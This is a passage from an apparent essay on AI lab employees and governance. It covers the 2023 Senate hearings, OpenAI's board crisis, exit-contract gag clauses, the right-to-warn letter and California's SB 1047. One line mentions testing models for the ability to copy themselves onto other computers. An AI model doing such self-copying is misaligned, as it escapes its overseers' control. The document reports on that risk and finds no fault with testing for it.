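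At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several labs agreed to let governments test new models before release. None of these commitments legally bound companies. Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", since nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Bengio went on to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, similar to one Sunak had proposed in his speech.

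### The Senate hearings and forums

At the May hearing, Altman himself asked for regulation. He proposed independent audits, tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself onto other computers, and an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of a licence the agency could take away. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, preferred that existing agencies regulate particular uses of AI.

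Blumenthal held another hearing on 25 July, with Amodei, Bengio and Russell as witnesses. In the transcript, a second volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he refers to an "existential threat" described by many experts with first-hand knowledge, and says he has concluded that the country needs a regulator. This is the clearest case of an American legislator citing the warnings as a reason to regulate AI. At both hearings, he and his colleagues also said they did not want to repeat Congress's failure to regulate social media in time.

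The witnesses at the two hearings were executives and professors. No lab employee below executive rank testified, although in May Blumenthal put into the record a letter from Ed Stackhouse, a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Amodei reported that Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study how AI might help people misuse biology. Researchers usually cannot choose, as a chief executive can, which of their company's findings to share with Congress.

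That autumn Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, one of them on doomsday scenarios. Musk, Altman and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft attended the first, along with union and civil rights leaders. Hawley objected to asking the largest companies for advice in private. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development and left the committees to draft any laws.

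Blumenthal and Hawley had meanwhile published a framework for licensing, and Blumenthal's office said he hoped to present legislation by the end of 2023. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor the pair's earlier bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media.

### President Biden's executive order

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Blumenthal praised them as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable". The executive order that Joe Biden signed on 30 October went further. It used a Cold War law, the Defense Production Act, to make companies tell the government when they were training very large models and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than had been used to train any model known at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters had to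 report them too.

Parts of the order resemble the pause letter, which had called for oversight of powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. The Future of Life Institute had also suggested measuring a model's power by the computation used to train it. But the order does not mention the letter, Hinton or the extinction statement, and other people had proposed similar measures, so the timing and similarity are not enough to credit the letter with the order. Biden also did not pause training, since companies could continue it if they filed their reports.

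Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Any president could revoke it, just as Google's leaders could drop the company's promise not to build AI weapons.

### Attention to present harms

The first paper the pause letter cited was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which had led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their two co-authors criticized the letter within days. They objected to its talk of "powerful digital minds" and argued that the harms of AI came from choices companies were already making. Their examples were exploiting workers, taking data without consent, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that forced companies to disclose their training data and held them accountable for what their products did.

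The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of concerns were "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported rules against present harms, including the EU's AI Act. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, also argued for addressing misinformation and malicious use alongside the risk of extinction. Some remedies serve both purposes. An audit can test whether a model shows racial bias and whether it helps users make weapons, and liability gives companies a reason to prevent both kinds of harm.

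The May hearing does little to support the charge of distraction. The dangers Hawley listed were lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinion, and damage to elections, and Altman remarked that the senators had spent most of their time on current risks. Britain fits the critics' account better, because fear of a poorly understood future danger accompanied a decision there to study AI and put off new laws. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, took up the critics' point in London on the day the summit opened. She asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

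### Advertising and regulatory capture

Gebru and her co-authors also accused the letter of feeding hype. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also telling customers and investors that the product is very powerful. The institute answered that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. The suspicion is reasonable for the lab chiefs, who had models to sell, but much less so for Bengio and Russell, who were university professors, or for Marcus, who had signed because he thought the existing models were unreliable and did not want bigger ones.

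In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research team, argued that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Burdensome licensing would hurt those models most. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. He warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave away its models and stood to lose from rules against doing so.

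Marcus had raised the same danger in the Senate in May, warning that heavy rules could "keep out the little players". Altman answered that regulation should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and leave room for start-ups and open-source work. The threshold in Biden's order followed that principle. But Altman also told Booker that having few companies at the leading edge had benefits, because there would be fewer to watch, and a critic could fairly take that as an argument for protecting OpenAI's position. Hawley, who expected the companies to capture any agency that regulated them, wanted to let injured people sue them instead.

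Congress created neither the agency nor the right to sue, so nobody can say whether licences would have protected the large labs. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous. That would be an odd position if he had wanted licences to keep rivals out, although he may have adjusted to a president who opposed such rules.

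## November 2023: OpenAI's staff bring back their chief executive

Six months after Sam Altman asked the Senate to regulate his industry, OpenAI's board dismissed him. Almost the whole staff threatened to leave unless he came back, and the board gave way within five days. The staff had not asked for any change in the law, and none resulted. But the episode is the clearest case of AI lab employees overruling the people legally in charge of them, and it helps explain why employees have rarely managed to do so over safety.

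### The board's legal powers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make artificial general intelligence, a better-than-human form of AI, benefit everyone. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to raise billions of dollars and offer staff something like start-up shares, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Every employee and investor signed an agreement that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

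The legal scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* that the nonprofit owned a company that managed the for-profit businesses, so Microsoft's 49% share of the main business gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board. A majority of directors could also add or remove other directors. *Non-profit motives* describes the board as "answerable only to itself".

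In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three held no equity in it. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive.

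### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

Much of what the public now knows about the dismissal comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. Sutskever had taken his concerns about Altman to the outside directors. He confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*, 2026). According to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, the memo ran to 52 pages, and by some accounts much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

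On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed Altman's dismissal. They announced it on Friday, writing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023), but gave no example. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigned within hours. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had received no warning.

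Over the weekend, investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI team and offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI.

The staff's letter appeared early on Monday 20 November. The signatories wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati signed first,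 and Sutskever also signed, although he was one of the directors being asked to resign.

D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held out through Monday but agreed late on Tuesday to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce chief executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an investigation by an outside law firm. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report of their findings.

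### What made the threat credible

Other companies badly wanted the staff's skills. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported. On Monday morning Murati urged Nadella to show support publicly, so that "we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's new lab, xAI. Nadella shared that worry and testified that he hired Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from joining a rival or starting one, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

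Microsoft's offer also strengthened the staff's threat to quit. An employee who resigns in protest usually does not know whether colleagues will follow, or who will pay the rent if they do not. Microsoft had promised to hire all of OpenAI's staff, under the boss they wanted.

Later accounts suggest that few employees wanted to go to Microsoft. Best of AI's *OpenAI employees really really did not want to go work for Microsoft*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, describes the threat as largely a bluff. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some doubted that it would. But the directors could not know how many people were bluffing, and losing even a quarter of the staff could have crippled the company if it included key people.

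The staff had a strong financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer for employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Within days of the dismissal, Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) reported that investors had planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. Divided equally among 770 people, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each, although former employees could also sell and some people held far more shares than others. Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned, and Gulf News reported its completion in February 2024.

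The tender offer explains why staff wanted Altman back better than it explains why anyone should have believed they would leave. Someone who moved to Microsoft would have given up the chance to sell. But if the board had already ended the sale by dismissing Altman, staying was worth much less than it had been on Thursday, and staff would give up less money by leaving.

Employees also felt pressure to sign the letter, according to the same Business Insider reporting. The chief technology officer's name was at the top, and anyone who refused was soon one of about two dozen, with a good chance of working under Altman again. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", Piedmont Exedra reported. In text messages shown at the trial, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the letter. Altman therefore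 knew about the letter before the directors received it, and had a say in its timing.

The 747 signatories preferred Altman's return to the company's collapse, but they did not necessarily all trust him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety (Sarkari Forms). Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, though he had written the case against Altman himself.

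The letter's effect on the outcome is uncertain. Murati had told Altman that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Investors were also pressing for his return, and Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. But Microsoft's offer would have been worth little if the staff had refused it, and investors could not have trained OpenAI's models themselves. The staff's support was probably necessary for Altman's return, even if it was not sufficient.

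### Whether the staff were right

The case against the staff is that they overruled directors who were doing their job. Aprill and colleagues argue that if the board doubted whether it could supervise Altman, it had a legal duty to act on that doubt. They add that the letter might have meant more if the signatories had not stood to gain from the company's valuation. The signatories had all agreed in writing that the mission came before their shares. Campbell testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

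An employee who cared a great deal about safety could reasonably have signed the letter. The board had asked staff to accept the loss of their chief executive, and perhaps of their savings, without giving a single example of what he had done. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, and SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft swallows OpenAI's core team* noted that the board had not explained itself even inside the company. It was also not obvious that safety was at stake. Toner said afterwards that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work, and Murati told the court that her criticisms of Altman were "completely management related".

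The staff might have split if they had known what their leaders knew. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the case against Altman, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy. The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle who was right about Altman.

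The board therefore damaged its own case by staying silent. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman without giving reasons, but it needed the staff's cooperation to run the company afterwards and did little to win it.

### Why the same power is weaker over safety

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees wanted Altman back for different reasons. Some wanted to sell shares, some admired him and some feared for the safety teams. A demand to delay a new model would split them, because they disagree about how dangerous the models are. It would also set them against the chief executive and the investors, who were on their side in 2023. Agreement is also harder in a larger company. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so 747 signatures would have come from only one in six of them.

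Equity gives staff a personal interest in rapid growth. Best of AI puts a typical OpenAI package in 2023 at $2 million in equity over four years, plus a base salary of at least $300,000. In August 2025, current and former staff planned to sell about $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). The company later raised the limit to $10.3 billion, but only people who had held their shares for more than two years could sell (Particle.news, *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation*). By August 2026 it had completed another sale, of about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion (李, *IPO前再套现*), almost ten times the valuation at stake in November 2023.

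Suppose an engineer at OpenAI is convinced that the next model needs six more months of testing. If she has worked there for 20 months, she cannot yet sell her equity, and the delay she wants might lower the price when she can. She may therefore wait until after the next sale to object, by which time the model has been released.

Selling shares can have the opposite effect, though, because someone with several million dollars in the bank can afford to resign. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. The pull of equity is probably stronger on recent hires, who have sold nothing, than on long-serving staff. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing, which would eventually let employees sell without waiting for the company to arrange it, although their wealth would still depend on the share price.

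Safety researchers have less leverage than the staff as a whole, because a lab can keep releasing products without them, at least for a while. In May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, OpenAI disbanded the team he had helped lead, which worked on the safety of future models. At the end of that year it dissolved Campbell's team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. About half of that team, including Campbell, left instead of taking other jobs at the company, and OpenAI kept growing.

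People who leave also tend to keep building AI. Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic. Murati now runs another lab, Thinking Machines, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Altman testified that xAI had tried to poach his staff, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). A researcher who quits over safety and does similar work elsewhere strengthens a competitor, and the first lab's leaders may then feel they have even less time for testing.

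## 2024: the OpenAI exit contracts and the demand for a right to warn

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Sam Altman and then signing the letter asking for his return. Jan Leike resigned the same week. The two had led the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) for future systems much smarter than people. Within ten days of their departures, a journalist had revealed that people who left OpenAI rarely criticised it because of terms in their exit contracts, and the company had promised to drop those terms.

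### What Jan Leike said

In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first posted only "I resigned". On 17 May he explained that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

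Aaronson, a member of their team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that OpenAI disbanded it by merging it into other teams. The work could have continued there, but many of the people who could have done it were leaving. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported former employee Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months.

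Leike's posts gave legislators a reason to worry about OpenAI, but he proposed no law. He knew how much computing power his team had received but published no figures, so outsiders could not judge whether it was too little.

### What departing staff had to sign

Few other former employees had said even that much. Piper (2024) explained why in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, which the news site Vox published on the day Leike posted his criticism. The article revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Vox published the documents five days later.

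OpenAI (2024) sent people who resigned a covering letter and a contract called a General Release. The letter said that anyone with vested "units", OpenAI's form of equity, had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. This condition came from the agreements under which staff had received their units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events. OpenAI's version included that promise, which covered claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, but it also restricted what the person could say in future.

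The nondisparagement clause forbade "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if made in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It also covered statements about the company's directors, staff and investors. It had no end date and no exception for criticism that was true or drew only on public facts. An engineer who left in 2024 might have broken it by writing in 2034 that a safety test OpenAI had published was careless.

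A separate clause required departing employees to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". They could tell only their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people told someone else. They therefore could not explain their silence, and outsiders could easily take it for approval.

If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the loser would normally pay the winner's lawyers.

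Companies that want a nondisparagement promise usually offer severance pay for it, but OpenAI's General Release offered only vested units that the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The deadlines made it hard to get advice. Although the letter allowed 60 days, the contract became void if the employee did not sign within seven. A company representative refused one person's request for another week to review it. Another person asked for two more weeks and received a warning that not signing "could impact your equity".

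Most people gave in. One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers that no longer mentioned cancelling his units but would exclude him from future tender offers unless he signed. The documents that set up OpenAI's equity holding company gave it complete discretion over who could sell. He would still have owned the units, but might have waited years for a chance to sell them.

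### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he came to believe there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and declined to sign the exit papers.

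Kokotajlo's vested equity was worth about $1.7 million. He wrote in a forum thread that this was probably about 85% of his family's net worth before he gave it up. That implies a total of about $2 million, so refusing to sign would leave the family with about $300,000. Time puts the equity at about $2 million, which at the same percentage would leave them with about $350,000.

If Kokotajlo had signed, he would have kept the $1.7 million on paper, but he might have lost all of it over a critical article years later. By refusing, he kept the right to give his opinion of the company and to criticise what was already public. He still had no right to reveal confidential information, because he had promised to protect it when he joined. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

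OpenAI later said that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who did not sign. If so, Kokotajlo kept his, but could not have counted on that when he resigned. The statement is also fairly weak evidence of restraint, because a company rarely has to carry out a threat when nearly everyone complies.

### What Sam Altman said he knew

On 18 May, a day after Piper's first article, Altman posted an apology. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Vox reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

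The documents made these explanations harder to believe. Kwon had signed a covering letter that told people to sign within 60 days or lose their units. Altman had signed the holding company's papers, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the same rule. The papers also allowed the company to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge.

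Altman's signature shows that he had approved the power to cancel equity a year before he said he was unaware of it. He may have signed without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

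### The release of former staff

Altman first said that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and OpenAI would fix it. People who feared the company would have had to approach its chief executive one by one. On 22 May, after Vox had published the documents, OpenAI announced that it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Senior people are probably more able to negotiate a mutual clause, so the exception may have left some of those who knew most still bound.

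OpenAI then emailed former staff. It told some that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, but released others only from the nondisparagement clause and a promise not to recruit its staff. One person who had worked there in 2017 received the narrower release and noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so they could now criticise OpenAI but could not reveal that they had promised not to. They asked the company for permission to disclose the promise, and it agreed.

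A forum post called *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. The secrecy clause may explain part of that gap. The post also listed former staff who held positions of public trust, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the American government's AI Safety Institute. It raised the concern that someone who might be legally unable to criticise OpenAI was helping the government to assess it. One commenter replied that officials in such jobs avoid criticising individual companies anyway. But officials can set aside that discretion in an emergency, whereas a secret contract might make them hesitate to speak.

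### Anthropic's terms

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in a forum comment that his company had used nondisparagement terms too. Anthropic had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that it had been removing the terms since 1 June. People who had signed them were free to say they had done so and to raise safety concerns.

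McCandlish added that Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on such a promise. This is an important difference from OpenAI, because an employee who turns down severance pay loses something extra but keeps what they have earned. Until the summer of 2024, however, anyone who had accepted Anthropic's terms might have been just as unable to criticise the company.

### The right to warn letter

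Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI had released its former staff. They asked AI labs to accept four principles:

1. A lab would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
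3. It would support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, provided that they protected trade secrets.
4. It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first principle. The fourth asked for the most, because it would sometimes let employees break their confidentiality agreements. William Saunders, one of the signatories, tried to limit its scope in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* by distinguishing trade secrets from other confidential information. He defined trade secrets as information about how a system works that would help another organisation copy it. Confidential information was a wider category that included internal discussions and safety measures that gave no competitive advantage.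 On his definitions, the method for training a model would be a trade secret, but a memo about managers ignoring a failed safety test would usually be only confidential.

Seven signers gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had worked at OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar at Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic, was the only current lab employee to sign openly. The four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous, even though the company had just promised to stop using nondisparagement clauses. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, which can take forms other than a contract.

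Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the signatories for free.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told The New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She said employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. She did not say whether OpenAI would accept the four principles. A company-run hotline meets only part of the second principle, because the signatories wanted employees to be able to reach people the company did not control.

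The letter described risks ranging from misinformation to human extinction but reported no particular incident, which also weakened it as a warning. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that many people still wanted to work there. Some signatories had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios.

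Kokotajlo did give one example in the NZ Herald. He said he had been told that Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the approval of a safety board it ran with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied at the time that the test had used any OpenAI model. Such disputes are hard to settle without internal records, which confidentiality agreements normally stop employees from publishing. The letter's lack of detail is therefore partly a result of the rules it was written to change.

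### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

By July, anonymous whistleblowers had taken the exit contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. The Washington Post (2024) obtained their seven-page letter to the commissioners, which referred to a formal complaint. The whistleblowers asked for an investigation into whether OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from reporting to regulators.

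The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule. The SEC also pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties that result from their information, and it has treated requiring people to give up this reward by contract as impeding them. The rule would not protect a warning about a dangerous model unless the warning also concerned a possible breach of securities law.

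The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* reports two of the main accusations: that OpenAI made employees give up whistleblower payments and required them to get permission before going to the authorities. According to Whistleblower Network News, the complaint also objected that the nondisparagement clauses had no exemption for the SEC.

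The exit papers that Vox published support the first accusation most clearly. They made departing employees waive any money they might receive for taking part in a government investigation. The evidence is mixed on whether employees needed permission to talk to regulators. One clause required former employees to get written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer before disclosing confidential information, but two others stated that employees could still communicate with government agencies. A lawyer might have concluded that a report to the SEC was safe, but an employee reading the contract without one, with seven days to sign, might well have thought otherwise. The complaint also concerned OpenAI's employment agreements, whose terms may have been stricter.

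The whistleblowers gave their letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had opposed restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade. His office gave a copy to the Associated Press, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees since 2023 had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He asked for answers and documents by 15 August.

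The second question was well chosen, because any record of such requests would have suggested that staff believed they needed permission. But Grassley's party was then in the minority in the Senate, so he could not compel a reply on his own. No outcome of the SEC complaint is publicly known, but SEC investigations are usually confidential, so the agency may still have looked into it. The following year, Grassley sponsored a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

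### Why OpenAI changed its contracts so quickly

OpenAI apologised one day after Piper's first article and released most of its former staff from their non-disparagement terms within a week. Leike had published his criticism the same day as the article. OpenAI responded to him with general assurances and, at the end of May, a new safety and security committee, but outsiders could not tell whether safety researchers received more computing power.

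Unlike Leike, who offered only his word, Piper had documents. Once Vox had published the contract, OpenAI could not claim that she had misunderstood it, and the signatures made it difficult to blame a junior lawyer. Altman's offer on 18 May was followed four days later by a general release, which suggests that the documents themselves had an effect. OpenAI said it was already revising the exit papers, so it might have changed them for future leavers anyway, but there is no sign that it had planned to free the people who had already signed.

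The request was also easy to grant. OpenAI had to delete some clauses and send some emails, without delaying a model, sharing a secret or, if its account is right, returning any equity. The right to warn letter asked for a promise not to punish certain leaks, which was harder to grant, and OpenAI responded with only a polite statement.

Above all, the contracts put the staff's own money at risk. Sources inside the company told Vox that its first report had caused "a firestorm" there. Even employees who thought Leike's fears about AI were absurd would have been angry to learn that they could lose units they had already earned. Nearly all of the staff had threatened to leave six months earlier, and the company had strong reason to avoid a second revolt.

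### Exit terms since 2024

Outsiders know about OpenAI's present exit terms mainly from the company's promises and from how former employees behave. The 2024 promise covered the "standard" exit papers, so the company could still negotiate a nondisparagement clause with an individual departing employee.

Some former staff now criticise the labs while still holding shares in them. In July 2026 Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that the leading labs were overvalued and advised eligible colleagues to sell. Fortune (2026) reports that he had about $700,000 in shares. Under OpenAI's old exit contract, publicly criticising the company's valuation could have put those shares at risk. Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. He still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic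 before any of his equity there vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation.

Former employees can still be at a disadvantage when they sell their shares. Fortune (2024) reported that in a December 2024 tender offer, staff could sell up to $10 million of vested stock each, but current employees had priority over former ones if more stock was offered than the buyer wanted. This applied to all former employees, whether or not they had criticised the company. OpenAI's undated agreement for job applicants also requires disputes about whistleblowing, retaliation and dismissal to go to a private arbitrator. A former employee who claims to have been dismissed for raising a safety concern may therefore never argue the case in open court.

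Removing nondisparagement clauses may matter less than the reaction to them suggested. A former OpenAI employee who had signed one, and later worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and lawyers later told them that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. They thought three other things discouraged criticism more: confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power to stop cooperating with critics or make life harder for their colleagues, and researchers' wish to appear neutral. OpenAI's concessions in May 2024 left all three in place. Former employees could now criticise what the company had published, but still risked a lawsuit if they disclosed confidential information.

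## 2024: testimony in the Senate and the fight over California's SB 1047

Three months after OpenAI backed down over its exit contracts, two of its former employees publicly questioned whether it was opposing a California bill, SB 1047, in good faith. State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in February 2024 to reduce the risk of catastrophes from the most powerful AI models. The legislature sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom on 9 September. While he was deciding, four people with inside experience of AI companies testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

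### What the bill would have required

SB 1047 covered only very large models. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the thresholds were $100 million in training costs and 10²⁶ computing operations, the same computing threshold as in President Biden's executive order. The bill also covered versions that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. The rules applied to any company doing business in California, so a lab could not escape them by moving its headquarters.

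Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or help to cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have sold a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explained that developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled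 caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

SB 1047's whistleblower clause addressed the gap in California's general statute. It would have let an employee tell the attorney general that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred the company from punishing the employee for it even if the company had broken no law. This would have covered Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case of the cyberattack model. The clause did not protect anyone who went to the press.

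### Companies and staff on opposite sides

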